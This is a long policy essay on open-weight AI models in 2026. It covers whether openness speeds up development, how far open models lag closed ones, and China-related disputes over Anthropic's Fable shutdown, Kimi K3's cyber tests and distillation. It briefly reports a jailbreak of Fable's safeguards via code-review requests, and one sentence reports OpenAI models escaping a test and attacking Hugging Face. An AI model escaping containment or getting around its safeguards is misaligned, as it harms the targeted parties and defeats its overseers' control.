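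Meta turned back towards open models in August 2026. Zuckerberg argued in an essay that American developers were at a disadvantage against Chinese rivals, including in training data, and that policy should reduce the barriers they faced. Nolan (2026) thought Meta probably hoped that openness would set it apart from companies with closed models and give it a political argument for support from users and the government. Zuckerberg's argument about Chinese rivals is about catch-up and does not answer the safety concerns he had raised a year earlier.

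## Do open weights speed up AI development?

Many people who fear fast AI progress, and many who want it, have assumed that open weights speed up AI development. LeCun gave this as a reason for openness in 2024, and critics of EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B had given it as a reason for caution. In July 2026 Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now works at OpenAI, argued that open-weight models slow AI down, calling them "inherently decelerationist".

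Releasing a model's weights could speed up AI development by helping some developers build better models sooner, but it could also slow development by making it less profitable for others to try.

### Bostrom's analysis of openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom asked separately whether openness speeds up AI development and whether faster development is desirable. He mostly used "openness" to mean promptly publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas, so only some of his reasoning applies to open weights.

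In the short run, he thought, openness mainly diffuses existing techniques. In the longer run, it also changes how much firms are willing to spend on new research. A firm pays for research because it expects to profit from the results, and it will profit less if everyone else can use them immediately. Economists have long described this as a trade-off, in which monopoly profits make existing products more expensive but help pay for new ones.

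Firms would still have some reasons to innovate in a fully open industry. Copying takes time, so an inventor has a short lead. A firm that does its own research stays skilled enough to use other people's. The firm may also sell something that becomes more valuable as its invention spreads, like a software company that gives away a program and charges for technical support. Researchers like to publish because it shows off their abilities, so open labs can hire them more easily. Openness also reduces duplicated work.

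Bostrom concluded that a general rule pushing every developer towards openness could either speed up or slow down progress. He thought a single lab choosing to be more open would plausibly speed it up, because other firms could still profit from their own inventions. But even this was uncertain, and he cited an economic model in which a philanthropist who gives inventions away drives out so much commercial research that growth falls.

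He was most confident about openness in theoretical research and methods of production, which he contrasted with developing "a particular product that directly competes with commercial alternatives". An open-weight model is often such a product, since a customer can run it instead of paying for access to a closed one. His view that one lab's openness probably speeds up progress is therefore weakest for open-weight models, the kind of release people now argue about.

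Bostrom expected more openness to have only a modest effect on the speed of AI development. He worried more that it would make the race closer, a concern Scott Alexander had raised in his story of Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them stay near the front. A leader that needed another six months to build and test a safety mechanism might then have to give up its lead. Openness could therefore make developers rush even if advanced AI arrived no sooner.

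### Ways a release could bring the frontier forward

Researchers use open models as a base for their own experiments. In a Harvard lecture, *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) listed Meta's LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3 and several of Alibaba's Qwen models among those used this way. Lambert helped build OLMo, a family of models released with their training data and code, and he credits openness with much of the AI revolution.

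This research can advance the frontier only if discoveries made on small open models also work on much larger ones and reach a lab that can afford to train them. That has happened with safety research, according to *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that frontier labs should have to release small versions of their models. It counts more than 60 peer-reviewed studies that used LLaMA-derived models to develop safety and interpretability tools, and reports that developers later applied several of these tools to closed frontier models. A technique for making models more capable could spread in the same way, even if, as Alexander argues, the people who download weights lack the computing power to become frontier labs themselves.

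In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) wants governments to stop frontier AI development altogether but does not call for a ban on open weights. The author fears recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors until nobody can contain them. The post argues that current open models are too weak to start this process, and that labs behind the frontier lack the computing power to use them for it. The author works for a company that serves open-weight models and discloses this at the top of the post.

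Open models can also produce training data. Any developer can run one privately and train another model on its answers, whereas a company that sells access to a closed model can look for suspicious accounts and block them. The leading lab has the least to gain from this, because its own models usually give better answers. Training on a closed model's answers also helps a follower catch up. In the most prominent accusation of 2026, the White House alleged that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had distilled its open model Kimi K3 from one of Anthropic's closed models.

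Rivals can learn from a model's technical report as well as its weights, and some open developers disclose a great deal. When Meta shared its OPT model with researchers in 2022, it also published the logbook of the training run. Outsiders know less about closed models. The research group Epoch AI's database has estimates of the computation used to train the open models DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b, but none for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Opus 4.1. However, disclosure does not depend on open weights, since a developer can publish a report without them, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.

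Competition from open models may also push closed labs to release sooner. Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), wrote that labs have to earn back their costs in the few months after a launch, before other models catch up and profit margins shrink, so "every week of delay" shortens that period. Ball was objecting to delays in releasing frontier models, but by the same reasoning, a lab that expects a free competitor in four months has less time for testing.

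Finally, cheap models could increase demand for computing power, because people who pay less for each task may give AI many more tasks. If chipmakers spend the extra income on better chips and more factories, frontier labs will benefit too. If supply can't grow quickly, users of open models will instead compete with those labs for scarce chips. Nvidia, which published the July 2026 industry letter supporting open weights, sells chips to both groups.

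### Dean Ball's argument

Ball made his case on 17 July 2026 in a post about Kimi K3, which onusoz (2026) reproduced in full. He thought the model was about as good at coding tasks as the best public models from the first three months of the year. He was surprised that "accelerationists", people who want AI to advance as fast as possible, were so excited about open weights, because "in the end, open-weight models deter further AI capex". Capex is capital expenditure, here mainly spending on data centres and chips.

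According to this argument, a lab spends billions of dollars training a frontier model and hopes to earn the money back by charging high prices while its model is the best available. If anyone can download a similar model a few months later, prices fall before the lab has earned back what it spent. Investors expect this and put less money into the next model.

When others challenged him, Ball distinguished adoption, or how quickly capable AI reaches users, from development, or how quickly the best AI improves. *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development* (Chizhik, 2026) reports that he thought open models were about as good as closed ones at speeding up adoption but significantly slowed development. Download counts for open models measure only diffusion (adoption), not acceleration (development).

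Epoch AI's database gives some support to the idea that followers can match an expensive model cheaply. Its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, gave OpenAI's GPT-5 150 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 148. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5, and Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained it with less than a tenth as much computation. The computation figure for GPT-5 is speculative, and estimates for training runs leave out failed experiments. Even so, investors in a frontier lab would have reason to worry about how long its lead will last.

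Open models could also slow closed labs down by depriving them of customer data. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) discusses research on "AI flywheels", in which data from customers help a developer improve its product, and treats this as the closest comparison to its own mechanism. A customer who runs an open model on a private server sends no such data to OpenAI or Anthropic.

Ball expected that if open models dominated, governments would end up paying for AI as a public service, which he called "full AI communism". He wrote that while he was in government, self-described accelerationists had lobbied him for a federally funded data centre, costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, where startups could train models and give them away.

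He discussed misuse separately, writing that open models as capable as Kimi K3 probably made the world a bit more dangerous, though not enough for most people to notice, and that later models would make it noticeably more dangerous. If he is right about both misuse and acceleration, people who fear misuse have a growing reason to oppose open weights, while those who fear acceleration have a reason to welcome them.

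Ball works for OpenAI, which competes with open models. Tim Sweeney, head of the games company Epic, compared him to a taco corporation warning about the geopolitical risks of a new taco brand. But OpenAI had signed the letter supporting open weights, so Ball's post did not simply restate the company's public position.

### Who would pay for the next model?

In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, the lawyer Kristian Stout (2026) replied that free alternatives do not necessarily discourage investment. Stout's example was Linux, a free operating system that is an alternative to Windows and macOS. Linux became the foundation for Android and much of cloud computing, and companies made money from products and services built around it. Economists call products that people use together complements. A company can profit from making one of them cheap if that increases demand for the other.

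Stout also thought Ball's position was inconsistent. If customers keep paying extra for the best model, free ones pose little threat. If they switch, they have decided the best model isn't worth the price, and Stout called that "competition, not communism".

In the second half of this reply, Stout concedes much of what Ball said about speed. If customers switch and labs earn less, the labs may well invest less, and the frontier will then advance more slowly. Stout argues that nobody should mind if that is what customers prefer. But someone can consistently think that frontier AI is valuable and that open weights could remove the money for it, because customers might benefit from a new model for years while its developer profits for only a few months. This is the incentive problem Bostrom described.

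In *Open-source communism*, the blogger continuouswritting compared weights to programming languages. Anyone can use Google's language Dart for free, and Google benefits from everything developers have built with it. The blogger expected customers to care less about raw intelligence as models became more alike, and American labs to win through better tools and integrations. That would keep the labs in business, but it could also lead them to spend more on tools and less on training the next model.

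Training costs are a problem for both comparisons. Artzi pointed out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that AI needs far more spending on hardware and energy, relative to its other costs, than traditional open-source projects do. Volunteers can write an operating system in their spare time, but they can't supply the data centre needed to train a large model. Artzi added that if the claims about distillation are true, open models are largely "hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp". In that case, if closed labs invested less, the open ones would eventually slow down too.

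Makers of open models have found some ways to charge for them. Lambert noted that the licences for Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark Open require a separate agreement from companies that earn more than $20 million by running the model for others. Revenue from these agreements could pay for some of the next training run, though Lambert cautioned that much of this licensing was untested in court. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) linked the capability gap between open and closed models to how open models are funded, and expressed doubt that open models would keep up in every area.

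Other critics disputed what should count as acceleration. Neil Chilson, formerly of the US Federal Trade Commission, said that Ball's claim holds only if one looks just at the speed of model development. On this view, people who use AI to solve problems also accelerate progress. Chilson's reply does not refute Ball's claim about the frontier, though he may be right about what society should value. The developer Krish Ray came closer to contradicting it by suggesting that spreading capable AI widely might be the most effective way to speed up progress. Chizhik reported that Ball accepted this argument for the short term but stood by his own for the long term.

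Ball's claim, taken narrowly, is that open models help AI spread but slow the building of ever larger and more expensive systems. The size of American investment is a reason to doubt that they slow it much yet. In the essay that Willison quoted, Ball wrote of companies building $100 billion data centres. In August, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) put Anthropic's revenue at more than $65 billion a year. Investors had kept investing even though open models had been only a few months behind closed ones since 2023.

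But those years may have been a poor test. Cloutier and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis said that nobody had used the open model DeepSeek R1 for economically valuable work, despite the excitement about it in January 2025. But they thought GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and other tasks behind Anthropic's growth. If so, closed labs did not face a serious free substitute until the summer of 2026, and it is too early to see how that has affected investment.

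How far customers appear to have switched depends heavily on where usage is measured. According to Vontobel's *Open vs. closed models* (2026), researchers at MIT Sloan and Georgia Tech estimated that closed models still accounted for about 80 percent of the text that AI models process worldwide. Chizhik put Chinese open-weight models' share of OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can easily change models, at about 61 percent in the spring of 2026. The customers who can switch most easily seem to have switched, which fits Ball's account, but most people use AI through chatbots whose makers choose the model.

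### How far behind are open models?

People often cite a narrowing gap between open and closed models as a sign that open weights are speeding up AI. Epoch AI has made the most careful estimates of this gap. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the highest-scoring open model on its index and found the last date when the best model in the world was not clearly better than that open model. The gap was the time since that date, and it averaged four months.

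This test is lenient toward open models. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of its benchmark data, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the comparisons. When it required the open model's main score to be higher, the gap grew to six months. Epoch also warned that it might have underestimated the gap. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than public ones, perhaps because their developers focus more on the public tests, and leading labs don't always release their best models.

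The programmer yaroslavvb (2026) made a similar comparison in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimates for more specific skills.

| Published | What was compared | How far open models were behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch's index, average since January 2023 | 3 months, or about 7 points | Epoch AI |
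| May 2026 | Epoch's index, average since January 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test), or 8 points | Epoch AI |
| June 2026 | Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2 only | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | Cyber capabilities, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

On Epoch's general index, the gap grew slightly between the two estimates. The figures for furniture and cyber capabilities measure narrower skills, so they don't show that it has grown further since. Danielms thought the gap was probably widening, at least if one counts the models that frontier labs use internally. According to Astral Codex Ten, it has stayed at about six months for several years. None of this fits the common impression that open models are rapidly catching up.

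Even if open models were closing the gap with the frontier, that would be evidence of catch-up, not acceleration. The gap depends on how fast both improve. It narrows if open models improve faster while the frontier advances at its old pace. The gap in points will also narrow if investors stop funding frontier models, as Ball fears, and the frontier slows down.

The gap in months between open models and the frontier can shrink because the frontier has sped up, even if open models have come no closer to it in ability. If the frontier rises at a steady rate, the gap in months is the gap in ability divided by that rate. Open models that are 8 points behind are eight months behind if the frontier rises by 1 point a month, but four months behind if it rises by 2 points a month.

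Epoch's scores also bear on Bostrom's worry about a closer race. In Epoch's May data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156. The best open model, Kimi K2.6, scored 152. A leading lab that stopped for six months of safety work would probably have lost its lead to a closed competitor before any open model overtook it. Open weights may add to the pressure on these labs, but the labs were already pressing one another hard.

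### What have researchers measured?

*Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) tried to measure how an open release affects research. It looked at the activity of language-model researchers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, before and after Meta released LLaMA in February 2023. It used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a comparison group over the same period. This cancels out any general increase in activity that both groups share.

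The researchers' activity fell sharply in the week of the release and then picked up. The study suggests that an advanced open model can do more than replace worse ones, and might set off a "snowball effect" of further progress. But it says that limits in the data and method rule out strong causal claims.

The timing is one reason for caution. ChatGPT had come out three months before LLaMA, and GPT-4 followed three weeks after it. Both gave people who worked on language models more reason to be busy than other programmers had, so comparing the two groups can't separate their effects from LLaMA's. GitHub contributions are also an indirect measure of progress at the frontier. A researcher who adapts LLaMA to run on a laptop may write a lot of code that no frontier lab will ever need.

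*Position* gives larger numbers but no comparison group. It reports that the original LLaMA paper had about 15,800 citations, the most of any AI paper from 2023, and that people had downloaded the most popular version more than 7.7 million times. These figures show that researchers used LLaMA a great deal, but without it, some would have used another open model and others would have worked on something else.

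The same paper has a little evidence relevant to Ball's claim. It says Meta reported no measurable drop in revenue from selling access to its models, and concludes that small open models do not hurt a developer's main business. But Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it had little to lose. Ball's claim is about how competitors' open models affect companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that depend on selling access to their models.

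To measure acceleration, researchers would have to estimate when the frontier would have reached a given level with and without a particular release. There is only one frontier, and open models have been part of the industry for the whole period covered by Epoch's estimates of the gap, so a graph of frontier progress can't show what would have happened without them. Researchers would have to study each mechanism of acceleration separately.

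To measure the effect of open weights on investment, researchers could compare what labs and their backers planned to spend just before and just after an unexpectedly good open model came out. Kimi K3 would be a reasonable case, if investors had not already accounted for its arrival. To measure the effect on research, they could trace which techniques in frontier models began as experiments on open weights. To measure the pressure on rivals, they could check whether labs moved launches forward or cut tests short when an open competitor appeared. Most of these records are inside the closed labs, which publish little about their methods and even less about their launch schedules.

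## Which danger is meant when China enters the argument?

Kimi K3, the open-weight model that prompted Dean Ball's argument about investment, came from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, which gave people in Washington other reasons to object to it. In debates over open weights, "China" can stand for at least four worries. Somebody, in the Chinese government or elsewhere, may use a model to do harm. Chinese developers may catch up with or overtake American ones. Rivalry between the two countries may make both build frontier AI faster and less carefully. Finally, Chinese companies may be stealing American technology, or giving products away to ruin their competitors.

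If the same model came from Canada, hackers could do just as much damage with it, so the worry about misuse would not change. The worry about catch-up would mostly disappear, because it depends on who builds the model. A complaint about theft would apply equally to a Canadian developer that trained the model the same way. A race depends on how other developers respond, and they might respond less strongly to Canada.

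### American weights in Chinese hands

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had adapted Meta's Llama for possible military use. According to the Reuters story in Dawn, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), the work was described in a June paper by six researchers from three institutions, two of them under China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researchers had fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama on military conversations and called the result ChatBIT. They did not specify exactly what the army would do with it, according to The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*.

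Meta replied that military use of Llama breached its terms of service. Those terms gave the company grounds for complaint, but Meta could not stop anyone who had the weights from using them.

The worry here is hostile use, though people disagree about whether a rival army's ordinary work counts as misuse. Llama probably added little to what the PLA could already do. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* pointed out that the marginal risk of an open model depends partly on who uses it. A state such as China may already have powerful closed models, while smaller groups may depend more on open ones.

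William Hannas, an analyst at CSET, told Reuters he did not see how anyone could keep China "out of the cookie jar" because the best Chinese and American AI scientists collaborate too closely (quoted in Pakistan Today's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*). Collaboration spreads ideas and methods more than weights, so Hannas was explaining why China would keep up with or without Llama, not how much harm an army could do with it.

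Mark Zuckerberg had made a similar claim in his July 2024 essay on open source. He argued that closing American models would not keep them from China, because its spies are skilled and a model fits on a thumb drive. He thought closing them would leave the best AI to a few large companies and America's adversaries, while universities and startups went without. If he is right about espionage, secrecy does little against a determined state. But stealing a closed model is still harder than downloading Llama, and the attempt may fail. The argument also doesn't apply to ordinary criminals, who have no intelligence service to steal models for them.

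### Chinese weights in American hands

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones. Until then, policymakers in Washington had mostly worried about American weights going to China. Now American companies could download Chinese weights, and policymakers had to decide whether that was a danger too.

Senator Josh Hawley, who had written to Zuckerberg in 2023 about fraud and malware, introduced a bill to ban both the export of AI models to China and the import of Chinese models. The two bans address different concerns. The export ban would be meant to keep American weights from Chinese soldiers and developers. The import ban would protect American users from hidden flaws in Chinese models, and American companies from competition, but it would not make DeepSeek's next model any less capable.

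Just Security opposed export controls on open models because they would be easy to evade and would do little about misuse inside the United States. It also noted that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's closed model o1 "for inspiration and training" when making R1, rather than building on another open model. Restricting open weights would therefore not have been enough to stop DeepSeek from catching up. The article also warned that treating open-source AI as a form of national power could encourage a reckless race.

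The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, supported open models. It argued that they could become worldwide standards in business and research, and that America needed leading open models founded on American values. A year earlier, NTIA had listed help for rival countries among the risks of releasing American weights. The plan instead treated the spread of those weights abroad as a way to gain influence, because foreign users would otherwise choose Chinese models.

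In *Two Loops*, written for a US commission that advises Congress on China, Luong (2026) reported that users had made over 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. She described a feedback loop in which wide use helps developers improve their models, which attracts more users. She also thought openness helped Chinese labs stay close to the frontier despite their shortage of computing power. Her phrase "acceleration of global uptake" refers to diffusion, and staying close to the frontier is catch-up rather than an advance of the frontier itself.

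### The June shutdown

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Mythos 5 has powerful hacking abilities. Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model, with safeguards meant to keep users from those abilities. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that the company could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everybody.

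The government's letter gave no details of its national security concern. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. The method was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic said that the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

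If Anthropic understood the order correctly, the government feared misuse, and the company's answer was about marginal risk. However, this account comes from Anthropic, which the decision went against.

The order's scope is a poor fit for a fear of misuse. If Anthropic had been able to check nationalities, an American criminal could have kept using Fable while a British hospital's security team could not. Export controls suit technology that a government wants to keep from foreign countries, but Commerce used one to deal with a fault that a user of any nationality could exploit.

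Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that others thought the administration was punishing Anthropic for refusing to let the Pentagon use its models without limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Ball said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on the company or extreme hawkishness about national security. He found it absurd that an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China would keep Britain from using America's best models. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that Chinese-born researchers would leave American labs for China, which would help it catch up.

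Ball also speculated that people who fear AI, perhaps including some of Anthropic's staff, might welcome the order because it could slow AI development. Kahn's report gives no sign that officials wanted slower progress, so this would have been a side effect. Anthropic said that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Even then, companies could still train new models, though they would have less revenue to pay for the training.

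Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, according to an Anthropic notice quoted by Willison (2026), and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day. By then some people were arguing that the order had helped China. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) relayed a CNBC report to that effect. *Model Panic*, from R Street, a think tank that favours limited government, made the case at more length.

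R Street's first argument was that restricting one model does not stop people from getting the same ability elsewhere. After Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April, two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, reported comparable results from running older open-weight models on the same code. Aisle compared its method to "a thousand adequate detectives searching everywhere". These results are a real reply to the fear of misuse, because they suggest that attackers could do without Mythos. But the firms searched code in which flaws had already been found, which is easier than starting from nothing, and finding a flaw is easier than building a working attack.

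R Street also argued that the 18 days offline helped Chinese developers and showed foreign customers that Washington could switch off American AI. The Chinese company Zhipu, which later made GLM-5.3, released GLM-5.2 the day after the order, and its founder publicly lamented the "sudden restriction of certain frontier models". Zhipu must have trained GLM-5.2 before the order, so the shutdown may have helped it sell the model but could not have helped it build the model. R Street gave no figures for customers who switched. Even if many did, that would not show that Fable was safe, and an official could accept losing customers to China in order to prevent cyberattacks.

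R Street's own evidence also counts against its relaxed view of open models. It reported that, within weeks, hackers on Russian-language platforms were discussing how to remove GLM-5.2's safety controls.

### Testing Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released its weights on 27 July. In between, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

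One test measured how far AI models got towards a working exploit for each of 41 vulnerabilities that people had found in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 percent and the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models took full control of the target in 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

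In the other test, models attacked a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. TechInformed noted that later steps take more work than earlier ones, because they need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. The model also started with access to the network, which nobody was defending.

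These results show a large gap in ability, but the gap in what an attacker can use may be smaller. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards for the tests, which ordinary customers can't do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block the attacks. Kimi K3 was also better than any earlier open-weight model, so its release gave criminals a more capable model to download.

UK AISI warned that releasing the weights of dangerous models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", and described the gap between open and closed models as time for defenders to prepare. A narrower gap in cyber abilities gives defenders less time, whichever country the open models come from. So even someone with no objection to China having good AI has a reason to care how quickly open models catch up.

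### The accusation of distillation

On 22 July, six days after the announcement, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Fable on an industrial scale. As Stout recounts, Kratsios said Moonshot had used a platform designed to avoid detection and had reached export-controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand. Hours later Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, raised the possibility of sanctions, saying that "open source is not open season on American IP". According to MeriTalk, the White House had already been making such accusations against Chinese companies since April.

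Stout observed that the alleged offences were fraudulent access to Anthropic's service and chip smuggling. Both would be just as serious if Moonshot had kept Kimi K3's weights to itself. Open weights made the harm to American companies worse, because customers could get something close to those companies' products almost free, but that is a complaint about trade. Stout doubted that a predatory pricing claim would succeed. Such a claim normally requires the seller to raise prices later, which would be hard for a company that has given its model away.

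China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation in a statement that CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The ministry said there was no evidence for it and accused the United States of "hegemonic behavior". It also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and that large American firms regarded the technique as common. This second defence is separate from the first, because how common distillation is doesn't matter if Moonshot did not distil Fable, and doesn't excuse the use of fraudulent accounts.

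The ministry's most specific point was that Chinese models had appeared too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them. This is somewhat persuasive for Fable, which was offline for 18 of the 34 days between the June order and Kimi K3's announcement. But a developer can train a model on its own data for months and then add another model's answers in a short final stage.

In September the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published a much more detailed accusation, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). It named six Chinese companies and said that Moonshot had taken "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train Kimi K3. The agencies believed the Chinese government probably knew.

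The advisory lists the American models that each company used, but the lists are not always convincing. GPT-5 appears among the models used for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, although DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and OpenAI did not launch GPT-5 until that August. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. They described the harm as a threat to "U.S. technological leadership", so the danger is that Chinese companies will catch up through what the agencies regard as theft.

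Distillation may even have made Kimi K3 less useful to hackers. The Decoder suggested that Moonshot had trained it mostly on Claude's answers about programming and general knowledge. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would contain little advanced hacking, which would explain why Kimi K3 did well on ordinary benchmarks but poorly on exploits. If distillation did limit hacking ability in this way, the limit did not last long for Zhipu, which the agencies also accuse of distillation. By September its GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits.

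### The industry's letter

On 24 July, two days after Kratsios's accusation, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and groups published a letter defending open weights. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign at first (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). OpenAI and Google added their names that weekend.

Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, pointed out that the signatories didn't mention China or Moonshot, even though officials in Washington were considering a crackdown on Chinese AI. Shepard also noted that wider use of open models could increase Nvidia's chip sales. The full text, in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), is mostly about the diffusion of AI. The signatories wrote that America's leadership should not depend on "one frontier AI model" but on an open ecosystem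 that reaches every sector. They argued that startups could then build on existing models and customers would not have to rely on a single supplier.

These are good reasons to let American businesses use open models, but they don't address the fear that China will build the most powerful AI. The signatories instead measure leadership by how widely a country uses AI, so a country with the second-best model could still be ahead if more of its factories and hospitals used it. Wider civilian use would probably not reassure a general comparing two countries' autonomous weapons.

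The letter does address misuse. It concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since a developer can't recall them and can hardly trace modified copies. It replies that defenders need models comparable to the attackers', and that many independent researchers can find faults that a single company would miss. In an incident that same week, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face used open-weight models to fend them off. This one case shows that open models can help defenders, but not that they help defenders more than attackers.

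On acceleration, the signatories saw a benefit in competition because it "spurs innovation". They recommended more computing power for startups and researchers, and wanted to keep "the frontier plural". Someone who fears a race would see more developers at the frontier as part of the problem.

### Amodei's two concerns

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July. By then Anthropic was the most prominent company that had not signed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported that David Sacks, a White House adviser, had accused it of using safety to protect its business. Amodei said Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights, and called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good".

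He then separated two dangers that much of the debate had confused. His primary concern was that an authoritarian government might overtake the United States in AI and use its lead for lasting military superiority or for repression. He called open weights irrelevant to this concern, and thought the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret for its army and security services. His secondary concern was that people might use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models might have serious alignment problems. He thought open weights potentially mattered to this second concern, regardless of which country they came from.

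Amodei's primary concern is a severe form of catch-up, in which the rival takes the lead. His secondary concern combines misuse with loss of control. Neither concern is about acceleration. The omission is noticeable because Anthropic had said in 2023 that it did not want to speed up AI capabilities, but Amodei was writing about a proposed ban on Chinese models and may not have thought the pace of American research relevant.

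He used the distinction to reject a ban on American businesses using Chinese open models. He argued that a ban would not stop the PLA from training its own model, and that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". This seems right on both concerns, but it leaves out the possibility that a Chinese model contains hidden flaws that endanger the business using it, which is the danger such a ban would address most directly.

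Anthropic supports three other measures, and they fit Amodei's concerns unequally well.

Keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China is the measure that best fits Amodei's primary concern, because a secret military model needs chips as much as an open one does. Amodei argued that China can't build more powerful models than America without American chips, because its own production is limited and better models take more computing power. He thought chip controls would also indirectly help prevent misuse by hampering developers beyond the reach of American law.

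Stout doubts that the controls can work for long. He cites a study of a 2007 American rule, which found that export controls at first reduced Chinese imports of the restricted technologies but led affected firms to do more research and file more patents in them. He thinks controls can at best delay China, and that their value depends on what America does in the meantime. Amodei's remedy can still be right if the decisive period is short, but Amodei did not say how long he expected the advantage to last.

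A crackdown on distillation fits the primary concern less well. By Amodei's account, distillation can't bring China level with America, so it can't by itself produce the outcome he fears most. Distillation might still contribute to that outcome if it kept China only a few months behind and China later gained an advantage in something else, such as computing power. A crackdown could delay the release of dangerous open models by making it harder for their developers to copy American ones, but Amodei did not make that argument. He presented the measure mainly as a way to stop China from getting around the limits on chips. The measure would also protect Anthropic's revenue, though that doesn't make it wrong.

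His last remedy, mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, addresses the secondary concern. He would use the results to judge whether open models are more dangerous. It doesn't address his primary concern, because an army would not submit a secret weapon. He acknowledged that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thought China might cooperate at least on biological weapons, which threaten it too.

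Two governments tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot released the weights, and found that its safeguards did not prevent hacking. Moonshot released the weights anyway, and neither government had authority over a company in Beijing. Defenders can use test results to prepare, but testing can keep a dangerous model off the internet only if someone can block the release. Amodei does not say in his reply what should happen to a model that fails. Anthropic had said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair legal process, but this power would apply to American developers and not Chinese ones.

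On misuse, Amodei and the signatories disagreed partly because they had different weapons in mind. The signatories discussed cyberattacks, in which a defender can use a model to find a flaw and fix it. Amodei's example was a pandemic virus, which he feared a capable model might help someone make quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. Open models could favour defenders in computer security but attackers in biology, in which case a single policy for all open weights would be wrong for one of the two.

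The signatories and Amodei partly agreed, since both wanted to deal with unlawful copying through targeted legal measures. The signatories also called for rigorous evaluation and protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Their position is close to Amodei's proposal if a laboratory test is enough to demonstrate a harm, but if it takes a real attack, the protection will come after the weights are public.

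### Washington and Beijing since August

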